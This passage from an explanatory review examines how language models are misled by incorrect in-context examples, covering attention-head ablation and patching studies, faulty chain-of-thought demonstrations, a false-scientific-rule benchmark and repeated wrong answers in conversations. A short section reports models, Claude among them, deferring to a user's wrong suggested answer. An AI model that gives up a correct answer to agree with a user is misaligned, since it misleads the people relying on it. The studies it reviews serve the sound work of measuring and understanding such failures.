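| All other tokens | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| **Score** | **0.55** | **0.00** | **0.05** |

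Head A puts 0.65 of its attention on the labels after plants and 0.20 on the other labels, so its score is 0.65 − 0.20/2 = 0.55. Head B attends to labels regardless of class. It scores zero because the other classes have twice as many demonstrations, and dividing by two corrects for that. Head C could be strongly class-sensitive, for instance if it attends to the words "tomato" and "garlic", but it puts little attention on the labels.

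In real models, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers, where accuracy with wrong demonstrations diverges from accuracy with correct ones. This pattern suggests that these heads cause the wrong answers, but doesn't show that they do.

### Removing five heads from GPT-J

To test for a causal effect, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. They chose the five using only the toy task, then tested the altered model on all 14 real datasets.

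With permuted labels, removing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it. GPT-J's average gap was 28 points, so a 38.9% cut is roughly 11 points. Removing the five heads lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by only about 1.3 points, so nearly 10 of those points came from better answers under wrong labels. Heads found using a task of sorting vegetables and sports also mattered for news and film reviews, so their role seems general.

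The results vary widely between datasets. The table shows how much of the gap disappeared with half-correct and with random labels. A negative number means the gap grew.

| Dataset | Half-correct labels: chosen heads | Half-correct labels: random heads | Random labels: chosen heads | Random labels: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.7% | 23.9% | 100.6% | 21.4% |
| Sentiment in poems | 66.4% | 17.4% | 39.0% | −17.1% |
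| News topics | 46.6% | 9.1% | 33.8% | 6.5% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 7.7% | −38.5% | 115.8% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | −5.2% | 7.3% | −1.2% | −2.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 15.1% | −16.5% | 31.5% | −18.7% |

Some of this variation is noise. For paraphrase with random labels, 115.8% equals 22/19 and 47.4% equals 9/19. With 1,000 prompts per dataset, the original gap was probably just 19 answers, or 1.9 points, so a few changed answers could shift the percentage greatly. Noise is a less likely explanation for the hate speech result. By the same calculation, its gap with random labels was about 8 points, as large as the gap on news topics, yet removing the heads did not reduce it, so other components must have carried the wrong labels on that dataset.

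Halawi and colleagues tested the third property, label promotion, by applying the logit lens to each head's output on the toy task. On average, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads clearly push toward the wrong label, but 6.5 does not measure how much they add to the model's final scores, because the lens first normalises each head's output, which scales up a small vector as if it were the whole residual stream.

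The five heads are only part of the mechanism, since removing 15, 35 or 75 high-scoring heads on the toy task helped more than removing five. Removing a head by setting its output to zero is also crude. If the output is normally far from zero, later layers receive input unlike any in training, which can lower accuracy for unrelated reasons. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the output with its average value instead.

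### Late attention compared with late MLPs

They also switched off whole groups of components in the late layers. This table gives the change in accuracy with permuted labels, in points:

| Model | Late attention off | Late MLPs off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | +10.2 | +0.6 | +10.3 |
| GPT2-XL | +4.1 | +0.9 | +2.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.9 |

In GPT-J, switching off late attention gave almost the entire benefit of stopping early. Removing five heads gave nearly as large a gain, by the rough estimate above. GPT2-XL shows the same pattern less strongly. For GPT-NeoX, all three changes are within the standard error, so there is little overthinking to attribute to either component. The evidence that attention matters more than the MLPs therefore comes mainly from GPT-J.

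### One false demonstration among several correct ones

Looking for the attention heads behind the errors in their arithmetic test, Jiao and colleagues identified two groups. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions in the prompt and change their output sharply when the demonstration there is false. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, show the largest drop in support for the right operation over the false one when the false demonstration appears.

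Removing five, eight or ten heads from either group gave these best results, as a percentage of the accuracy before removal:

| Model | Best gain, vulnerability heads | Best gain, susceptible heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

Removing random heads lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 4.9%, so the two scores do identify relevant heads. But the gains varied erratically with the number of heads removed. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads made no difference, removing eight produced the 11.1% gain, and removing ten produced a gain of 8.2%. The larger model in each family also gained less. Larger models may spread the effect of a false demonstration over more heads, though two pairs of models are too few to establish this.

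The late, susceptible heads seem less tied to one task than the vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, arithmetic and a task with invented words shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads, but only four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Removing susceptible heads chosen using the invented-word task improved arithmetic by an average of 3.8% across the models.

### Patching the all-"cat" prompts

Liu used activation patching to find out which parts of Pythia-1B produce the collapse that occurs when every demonstration has the label "cat". For each description of a dog, Liu ran the model on this prompt and on a matched prompt with balanced labels. Liu then inserted the attention outputs at the final token from the balanced run into the all-"cat" run. The measure of success is:

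```
recovery  =  (P(dog) after patching − P(dog) with all "cat")
             / (P(dog) with balanced labels − P(dog) with all "cat")
```

Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 with balanced labels. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4% (uncertainty range 84% to 112%). Patching the MLPs did little (6.0% in layer 7 and −0.4% in layer 11).

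With balanced labels, Pythia-1B chose "dog" for only 56% of the dogs, so full recovery here means the patch returns the model to performance not much better than chance.

The choice of layers is more convincing. Liu tried all 560 combinations of three layers out of 16, and the average recovery was only 18%. The chosen combination ranked second, and all of the top ten included layer 7. Recovery with the chosen layers was also between 95% and 117% on held-out orderings of the demonstrations. However, those prompts only rearranged the same eight demonstrations, so the test doesn't show that the same layers would matter with different demonstrations.

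Liu then patched individual heads, adding them in order of how much each recovered alone:

| Heads patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Best head (layer 10) | 16.7% |
| Best two (layers 8 and 10) | 39.1% |
| Best four (layers 7, 8 and 10) | 87.6% |
| Best eight | 129.8% |

Patching four of the model's 128 heads was therefore enough to close most of the gap. None of the best eight heads is in layer 11, yet patching that whole layer closed 42.4% of the gap by itself, so there must be more than one way to restore the answer.

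In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was less concentrated. Patching the best three layers recovered 41.9%, and reaching 89% took five of the 16 layers. Liu cites the 100% recovery from patching all 16 layers as confirmation, but that result is guaranteed. The two prompts end in the same token, so replacing every attention output at that position rebuilds the balanced run.

### Sufficient but not necessary

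Liu also tried setting heads to zero, as Halawi and colleagues had done, but the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy with balanced labels got worse. The paper is inconsistent about which heads Liu set to zero. In the results, they are heads flagged by direct logit attribution, which measures how far each head's output points toward "cat" rather than "dog". In the discussion, they are the four heads from the patching test.

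A component is sufficient if changing it alone restores the correct answer, and necessary if removing it eliminates the error. A component can meet one condition without meeting the other because patching changes a component's output, whereas ablation removes it. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 6 logits, with four heads contributing 1 each and the rest of the model contributing 2. In a balanced prompt, the same four heads would each contribute 1 in favour of "dog".

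| Intervention | Lead of "cat" over "dog" | Share of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.2% |
| Set the four heads to zero | 2 + 0 = 2 | 12% |
| Patch the four heads | 2 − 4 = −2 | 88% |

Setting the heads to zero removes their support for "cat" but doesn't change the answer. Patching the same heads replaces that support with support for "dog", and the answer changes.

This also affects what Liu's patching can show. The balanced prompt's demonstrations contain the label "dog", and the patched heads may carry that word over. The patch would then supply an answer from outside the run, instead of letting the model output one it had already worked out.

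Redundancy is another reason why removal can fail. Liu suggests that other pathways compensate when heads are missing, which researchers call the "Hydra effect". *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a model that developed many induction heads whose effects added up. Removing any one except the strongest made almost no difference to performance. Switching off every head in the layer except one was more informative, because how well a head performed alone closely matched its strength as an induction head.

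Feucht and colleagues distinguish two routes for copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, and removing the concept heads damaged translation. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either route can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. A label such as "positive" is an ordinary word, so a model might still copy it after losing one of the two routes.

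The difference between the prompts is one likely reason that removing five heads worked in GPT-J. With two classes and flipped labels, a prompt contains both label words, and a head that attends to all the labels equally favours neither. Only class-sensitive heads consistently push toward the wrong label, and a model may have few of those. When every label is "cat", any head that attends to labels will promote "cat", whichever demonstration it attends to, so there are many more heads to remove.

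The same distinction weakens Liu's argument that false induction heads can't explain the results with assorted nonsense labels because the heads would have no single word to copy. The argument is fair for heads that select by class, but not for a head like B in the earlier table, which attends evenly to every label.

### The same mechanism can carry a useful rule

Copying can't explain every case in which a model follows false demonstrations. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model may complete "3+3=" with "7", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced how Gemma-2 9B does this. They propose the following steps:

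1. When the model reads "1+1=", its early layers draft the answer "2". The next token turns out to be "3", and heads that attend to the preceding token record the discrepancy there.
2. At the final "=", other heads attend to the earlier answers, retrieve the discrepancy and write "add one" into the residual stream.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

Ye and colleagues call the heads in the second step function induction heads, because they work like induction heads but transfer an operation instead of a token. Each head writes only part of the operation. For instance, one promotes the number just above the sum, and another promotes all larger digits.

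With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 9B got 86% of these off-by-one sums right. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums. The model then scored 0% on the off-by-one rule and 100% on ordinary addition. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The experiment used patching, so it doesn't show that zeroing the heads would work as well.

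The same six heads also helped the model learn legitimate new rules. Replacing their outputs substantially lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, on a Caesar cipher (which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet), and on addition in base 8. These are valid tasks, and the model can identify them only from how the example answers differ from what it would otherwise predict. A model without these heads would be less likely to repeat a consistent mistake, such as an off-by-one error, but also less able to follow an unusual instruction given by example.

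All of the tasks involve some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the heads can carry every kind of rule. The model was also poor at rules that apply only under certain conditions. When base-8 sums required it to change both digits of the ordinary answer, it did so in only 16 out of 100.

The small loss with correct labels in GPT-J may understate how much removing such heads can hurt performance, because Halawi and colleagues tested familiar tasks, such as judging reviews, where a model can rely on its training. The loss is likely to be larger when the model can learn the rule only from the demonstrations. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to near the level of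 random guessing.

Blocking copying heads can do slight harm even when a prompt mixes useful and irrelevant text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tested prompts that placed both kinds of text before a question. Stopping eight copying heads from attending to that text lowered the right answer's logit in all five models, by 0.026 to 0.145.

Function vector heads also matter for few-shot prompts. They carry a compressed representation of the task from the demonstrations to the query. In a comparison of 12 models, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that removing these heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Ye and colleagues found no overlap between the function vector heads and function induction heads of Llama-2-7B, though they suspect that both belong to the same broad type.

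### Late neurons in Qwen3-4B

Li and colleagues linked late neurons to false scientific rules from a benchmark called FakeContext-Bench. These neurons are inside the MLPs, outside the attention heads. A neuron qualified if it became more active when the prompt included the false demonstrations, did so fairly consistently, and pushed the output toward the false answer.

Li and colleagues selected neurons using 486 false rules and tested them on 209 others. Resetting 50 of them to their values without demonstrations had only a small effect, and resetting fewer had a smaller one:

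| Neurons reset | Change in margin (logits) | Increase in the odds of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.047 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.069 | 7% |

Resetting random neurons from the same layers had even less effect, which suggests that the search found neurons that matter. But Li and colleagues' standard error, about 0.035, is of the same order as the changes. The three highest-ranked neurons also weren't very consistent, becoming more active with the demonstrations for only 60% to 63% of the rules, when chance would give about 50%.

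The highest-ranked neuron shows why direct attribution needs a causal test. The researchers calculated that the change in its activity should favour the false answer by about 1 logit on average, but resetting the top five neurons moved the margin by only 0.024. One likely reason is that the calculation omits the model's final normalisation, which can greatly shrink a single neuron's contribution.

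The late MLP effect in Qwen3-4B may not contradict the GPT-J results, where switching off the late MLPs barely helped and switching off late attention recovered about 10 points. Li and colleagues didn't test any attention heads, so their results don't show whether heads or MLPs matter more in Qwen3-4B. The two findings could also describe different stages of one process. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate neurons that make the model repeat it. In that case, the late neurons would respond to information that heads had already brought from the demonstrations.

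The tasks differ too. In GPT-J's prompts, the wrong answer was a label that a head could copy. Li and colleagues' false rules often require a calculation, such as a formula for force that ignores an object's starting speed, and the false answer need not appear in the demonstrations. The model would then have to infer the rule and apply it to new numbers. This is closer to the off-by-one sums than to copying the label "sport" from "tomato" to "beet". Heads like those in Gemma-2 9B are therefore a more plausible source of these errors than false induction heads, but testing this would require patching them on the false scientific rules.

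## Wrong reasoning, false rules and repeated mistakes in current models

In a classification prompt, a mistake is usually a wrong label. A worked maths problem can also have faulty steps that end in the right answer, sound steps that end in a wrong one, or steps that correctly apply a false rule. These demonstrations contain a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer, and lead the model to write out its own reasoning too. The model then has a chance to work from the question instead of copying an answer, but it can also copy the bad reasoning.

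### Faulty steps with right answers

Early studies found that many faulty steps did little harm. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) gave the 62-billion-parameter PaLM worked examples containing false statements, such as "5 + 3 = 7" or a date calculation that was off by two days. They compared these with examples that had correct explanations and examples that had answers but no explanations.

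| Task | No explanations | Correct explanations | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 71.1% | 93.7% | 46.0% |

In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The explanation names the player's sport and the sport that the action belongs to, and the answer is "yes" if the two match. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced one of the two sports with a wrong one, for instance soccer instead of basketball. If they left the answers unchanged, the explanation for a plausible sentence named two different sports but still led to "yes". This reverses the rule, so the example works much like a flipped label. PaLM scored 46%. By the estimate used for flipped labels, it would have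 followed the reversed rule on about 55% of the questions, but a confused model that was guessing would also score close to 46%.

Scattered false sums such as "5 + 3 = 7" give PaLM no rule to carry over, and it can still add up the numbers in the next question. Changing the subject of an explanation lowered accuracy more than changing its arithmetic. When a problem was about toys but its explanation was about someone else's cookies, with correct sums, accuracy on the maths problems fell to 16.6%.

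Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, went further by rewriting whole explanations by hand so that hardly any of the reasoning was valid. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35 of them. The table shows how they altered the explanation for this problem and how text-davinci-002 then scored on 800 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

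| Explanations in the demonstrations | The chocolates example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4% |
| Correct | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Numbers in the wrong order | Right sentences, with the sums in the wrong places | 35.8% |
| Unrelated story | The right sums, but about the length of Patricia's hair | 32.8% |
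| Unrelated numbers | 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 chocolates | 27.5% |
| Sentences in the wrong order | The chocolates are eaten before anyone has counted them | 25.8% |
| Unrelated story and numbers | 50 − 29 = 21 inches of hair | 11.0% |

The 6 in the invalid version has no justification and is there only to reach the right answer. Even so, the model kept 81% of its accuracy, or 73% of the gain from correct explanations. When it answered correctly, its own reasoning was almost always valid, so it hadn't copied the bad logic.

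Counts reported by Wang and colleagues suggest a systematic difference between valid and invalid explanations, although the researchers conclude that one is unlikely. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts gave the right answer. It was the prompt with valid explanations on 134 of them and the prompt with invalid explanations on 62. If validity made no difference, each number would be close to 98 and would rarely differ from it by more than 14. The nine-point loss in accuracy is therefore real, but it is small given that the invalid explanations make no sense.

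When the demonstrations had an unrelated story and numbers, the model did copy their irrelevance, and 15 of the 20 explanations that the researchers examined had nothing to do with the question. This row of the table exaggerates the effect of irrelevance on accuracy, though, because its demonstrations also end in a wrong answer (21 instead of 39), as do those with only unrelated numbers. Demonstrations with an unrelated story but the right sums are a fairer test, and they lowered accuracy by 15.7 points.

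These results suggest that the model copied the format of the explanations in the demonstrations and relied on its training for the arithmetic. Models with more relevant training lost less accuracy. None of the changes significantly affected Flan-PaLM, whose training had included written reasoning for both of the study's tasks, maths and factual questions.

A model's ability to do the arithmetic itself doesn't always protect it from errors in its examples. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that wrong intermediate results lowered the accuracy of OPT and two early GPT-3 models on all three of its tasks, although many of the corrupted explanations were still better than none. Larger losses appear in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), where irrelevant material in the explanations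 lowered performance by 0.4% to 19.8% and inaccurate material by 2.0% to 66.8%. Inaccuracy did more harm than irrelevance there, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible if the irrelevant material was added to a sound explanation, because a model can then skip the useless remarks and use the rest, which it can't do when the whole explanation is about something else.

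### From five faulty examples to forty

The early experiments used only a handful of demonstrations. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, raised the number to 40, in a study of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made two kinds of faulty example:

- False-answer examples had correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. This was a random number for GSM8K, a random date for date questions, and the opposite answer for a yes-or-no task about whether a coin is still heads up.
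- False-reasoning examples had the right final answer and corrupted steps. The researchers swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, moved dates by 30 days, or turned "flipped" into "not flipped".

With four or five incorrect examples, accuracy was nearly the same as with correct ones. With 40, it roughly halved on GSM8K and the date questions, for both kinds of fault. The earlier finding of little harm was therefore partly a result of short prompts, as it was with flipped labels.

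On the coin task, examples with opposite answers lowered accuracy more steeply than on any other task, and an eight-billion-parameter model began to reverse its answers systematically. Examples with false reasoning made little difference. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the task having only two possible answers, which makes it easy to link the right answer to a pattern. The way they corrupted the steps may also have contributed. If every "flipped" becomes "not flipped", the steps still track the coin, but with the labels reversed.

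The effect of the random answers in GSM8K is harder to explain, because they follow no rule that a model could learn. But the model can learn from 40 of them that the final answer has little to do with the reasoning before it. Accuracy counts only the final answer, so the model may have lost some points on questions where it reasoned correctly and then wrote down a different number. Yang and colleagues don't say how often this happened. In a case study, they also found that the probabilities of the model's chosen words fluctuated more after either kind of faulty example, which they interpret as a loss of confidence.

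In the same study, explanations from another task did little harm. Models that saw worked examples about sports or coins still used mathematical reasoning to solve GSM8K problems, and some scored nearly as well as they did with maths examples. Irrelevant explanations were harmful in the 2022 study, but there the explanation didn't match its own question. A sports explanation for a sports question still shows a model that the reasoning should be about the question asked.

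### Correct solutions that mislead reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. Demonstrations can lower these models' accuracy even when every step is correct. DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without demonstrations because of this risk, and OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series models.

One explanation was that the usual worked examples were too short and simple for such models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with their solutions. The five models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and two had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

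All five models did worse with the demonstrations than without them. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong school mathematicians, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a six-point loss is about two problems, but every model did worse on both tests. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the solutions' content from the effect of their length, so some of the loss could come from putting thousands of extra words in front of the question.

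*From Harm to Help* gives two reasons for the losses. Models copy steps from a problem that looks similar, and they fail to apply a method that would have helped. In one of its examples, no chosen chair in a row of 16 may have chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three consecutive chosen chairs. The demonstration used a different rule, which excluded certain neighbouring pairs, and the model then forbade any two chosen chairs from being adjacent. If eight chairs are to be chosen, the correct rule allows 2,907 arrangements and the stricter one allows nine.

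The main example of copying in *From Harm to Help* is less convincing. The demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the test question is about numbers made from the same digits that are divisible by 22. In the model's solution, the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, which the paper treats as a step wrongly carried over from the demonstration. But if the number uses each digit once, the step is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even, and a difference of 22 is impossible with these digits, so both sums are 18. The model may still have copied the step, and divisibility by 22 also requires the last digit to be even.

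The researchers also had models write their reasoning with the demonstrations in the prompt, then removed the demonstrations before the final answer. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so errors in the reasoning must have caused much of the drop.

### A false rule that every example follows

Invalid steps and random answers are inconsistent, which gives a model some reason to distrust them. FakeContext-Bench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, removes this clue. Each prompt states a false theory and gives demonstrations that apply it consistently. In one prompt, the user claims that the average force on an object is its mass times its final speed, divided by the time taken. The correct formula uses the change in speed instead of the final speed.

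| | Mass | Speed before and after | Time | Answer under the false rule | Real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 kg | 10, then 15 m/s | 5 s | 6 N | 2 N |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 kg | 4, then 12 m/s | 6 s | 6 N | 4 N |
| Demonstration 3 | 5 kg | 7, then 14 m/s | 2 s | 35 N | 17.5 N |
| Question | 4 kg | 12, then 18 m/s | 3 s | 24 N | 8 N |

The prompt shows the false answers for the three demonstrations, and the model must supply the fourth. The benchmark has 3,500 such items, five versions of each of 700 false theories. The theories are divided evenly among physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. Two hundred come from real pseudoscience on the internet, and the researchers wrote the other 500 in the same style. The correct answers are based on textbook principles.

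The main measure is the Reality Rate, which leaves out responses that match neither answer:

```
Reality Rate  =  real answers / (real answers + answers under the false rule)
```

Li and colleagues tested six recent models from OpenAI, Google and four Chinese developers:

| Model | Real answer | False rule's answer | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 10.00% | 55.08% |
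| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 9.97% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 7.60% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 8.11% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 10.06% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 5.20% | 13.56% |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer more often than the false one. The list includes no Claude or GPT-6 models, so it doesn't cover all of the strongest systems of late 2026. Still, the results show that following false examples is not confined to small or old models.

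The scores don't show how much of this the demonstrations caused, because Li and colleagues report no results for these six models on the questions alone. They did run that comparison on Qwen3 base models. Removing the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by 29.83 points on average, removing the written claim that the theory was true raised it by 7.53, and removing both raised it by 43.82. The demonstrations therefore influenced the models much more than the claim did, even though the claim can include the formula itself.

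The last figure also shows that not every model can realistically reach 100%. The Qwen3 models whose scores Li and colleagues report start from 24% to 28%, so with nothing misleading in the prompt they would reach only about 70%, and nearly a third of their answers that matched either option would still follow the false theory. One likely reason is that many of the theories resemble common misconceptions, which a small model may repeat even without a misleading prompt.

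### Whether the prompts ask for the real answer

A low Reality Rate shows that a model was misled only if the prompt made clear that the user wanted the real answer. In the force example, the user asks for the "actual average net force" on a "real object", which suggests that they want the textbook physics answer. But they have already said that the invented force is the object's actual average net force, and under that definition 24 is correct. The prompt also ends with "Answer:" after three solved problems of the same form, which makes it look like an exercise in applying the user's law.

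Li and colleagues made this ambiguity deliberate. They never tell the model that the rule is false or that it should ignore the examples, because they want it to infer this from hints, such as the rule being someone's personal theory. This tests judgement fairly, since a person with a mistaken theory is unlikely to label it as mistaken. A helpful human expert would probably give both numbers and explain the difference.

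When a reply contains both the real answer and the one that follows the false rule, the benchmark's automatic scorer looks for the model's final conclusion and counts only that. Li and colleagues compared the scorer with human judgement on 100 such replies. It agreed on all 43 that people judged to follow the false rule, but on only 47 of the 54 that people judged to give the real answer. The scorer has to choose one of the two answers, so it must have counted the other seven as following the false rule. For a model that always mentions both answers, this could lower the Reality Rate by about seven points, which is enough to change the order of the models in the middle of the table but far too little to explain Gemini 3.5 Flash's score.

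Gemini's score is also hard to explain by ignorance. It is lower than the 27.58% scored by Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, and Gemini gave unrelated answers less often than any other model in the table. It was evidently good at working out the false rule and applied it most of the time. The final answers don't show whether it took the rule to be true or assumed that the user wanted it applied.

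Li and colleagues tested three rewordings of the general statement about where the theory applies, and the Reality Rate of the Qwen3-8B base model stayed between 23.89% and 27.51%. The exact wording therefore matters little. But all the versions had the same meaning, so this doesn't test whether the model misunderstood what the user wanted. Adding "use standard physics" to the question would test that. If the scores then rose steeply, most of the errors would have been such misunderstandings.

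### The size trend on false rules

Li and colleagues also report that larger Qwen3 base models are slightly worse at resisting the false rules. As model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%.

The drop is weak evidence of a trend because nearly all of it is in the largest model. The models with four and eight billion parameters scored 27.66% and 27.51%. The benchmark also has only 700 independent theories. If a model tends to succeed or fail on all five versions of a theory together, each score is uncertain by about 1.6 points, and a difference of 3.5 points between two models could be due to chance.

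The more reliable finding is that the Reality Rate didn't rise with model size. In the flipped-label tests on this model family, larger models had stronger priors but were also more influenced by the demonstrations, and here the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

### Wrong answers to the same question

In all of the prompts so far, the wrong answers belong to other questions. In a conversation, the prompt may already contain a wrong answer to the question being asked, because the user suggested it or the model gave it earlier. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied both cases in *Pigeonholing*. In the first, the user asks a question and adds a wrong answer that they think is correct. In the second, the user asks the same question several times, the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time, and the user then asks again without anyone having pointed out the mistake.

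The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 questions about the geometry of shapes, with 50 attempts at each. The wrong answer was usually the model's own most common mistake, or a random number from 0 to 100 if the model never made a mistake on that question.

| Model | Question alone | After two wrong turns | After a wrong suggestion | Relative losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
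| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 64% and 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 6% and 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 41% and 36% |
| Average | 65.0% | 44.7% | 42.6% | 37% and 39% |

Nam and colleagues report relative drops in accuracy of 38% in maths and 40% in coding. In maths, average accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points after wrong turns and 22 after a wrong suggestion. The losses varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% of its accuracy in both cases, while Claude lost five points after wrong turns, which is about two of the 43 questions and could be noise.

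The coding figure is harder to interpret. For each model, the researchers chose 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first try. Earlier mistakes lowered success on these by 36% on average, and a user's wrong suggestion lowered it by 45%. A model would normally have a low success rate on such problems, so a large relative loss may be only a few percentage points. For example, a fall from 20% to 12% is a relative loss of 40% but only 8 percentage points. The 45% figure doesn't measure how much a wrong suggestion would lower success on ordinary programming problems.

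Repetition made the damage worse. Nam and colleagues tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with wrong answers drawn at random from the options:

| Model | No wrong turns | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% |

The losses varied widely between tests. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, Qwen3-4B fell only from 65.7% to 63.6% after five wrong turns. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, it fell from 40.9% to 15.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low means the model was choosing the wrong answer it had been shown. Seven open models were tested on the same questions. After two wrong turns, 45% to 87% of their wrong answers repeated the one they had been shown, and after ten, 75% to 99% did. If their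 errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the share would have been a third.

Nam and colleagues report that a model's accuracy on a question asked alone was only weakly related to its accuracy on that question after wrong answers. Their figures support this for GPT-4.1 and for small models after many wrong turns. For Claude and Gemini, the two stronger models, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.74, so these models did tend to stay right on the questions they found easy.

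### How repeated answers differ from demonstrations

A demonstration answers a different question from the one the model is asked, so an incorrect demonstration misleads the model only if it infers a false rule, copies a label that is frequent or recent, or treats the two questions as alike. When the prompt already contains a wrong answer to the same question, word for word, the model can go wrong just by copying it. A correct earlier answer would help just as directly.

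Five demonstrations that follow a false rule make that rule more plausible because each is a separate case, whereas five copies of one wrong answer contain no more information about the question than a single copy. The repetition might even make a careful reader suspicious, since people seldom ask a question again if they are happy with the answer. But the models in Nam and colleagues' tests mostly became more certain. On GPQA questions, the seven open models' answers grew less varied as turns with wrong answers accumulated.

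A user's suggestion adds social pressure, which a list of labeled reviews doesn't. A model that repeats a user's wrong answer may be deferring to the user instead of continuing a pattern. Wrong suggestions from the user and the model's own wrong turns had similar effects on GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but Claude lost three times as much accuracy after a user's suggestion as after its own wrong turns. For Claude, deference to the user seems to have mattered more than repetition.

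Models can also repeat a mistake without repeating the answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts in the prompts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10% to 20%. They counted the changes needed to turn the structure of the old reasoning into that of the new, and found that the new attempts tended to contain similarly structured errors. The effect persisted even when the model was told that the earlier attempt was wrong or correctly judged it wrong itself. This is a problem for systems that ask a model to improve its work by reading its past failures. In the worst-affected models, repeated revision made the results worse.

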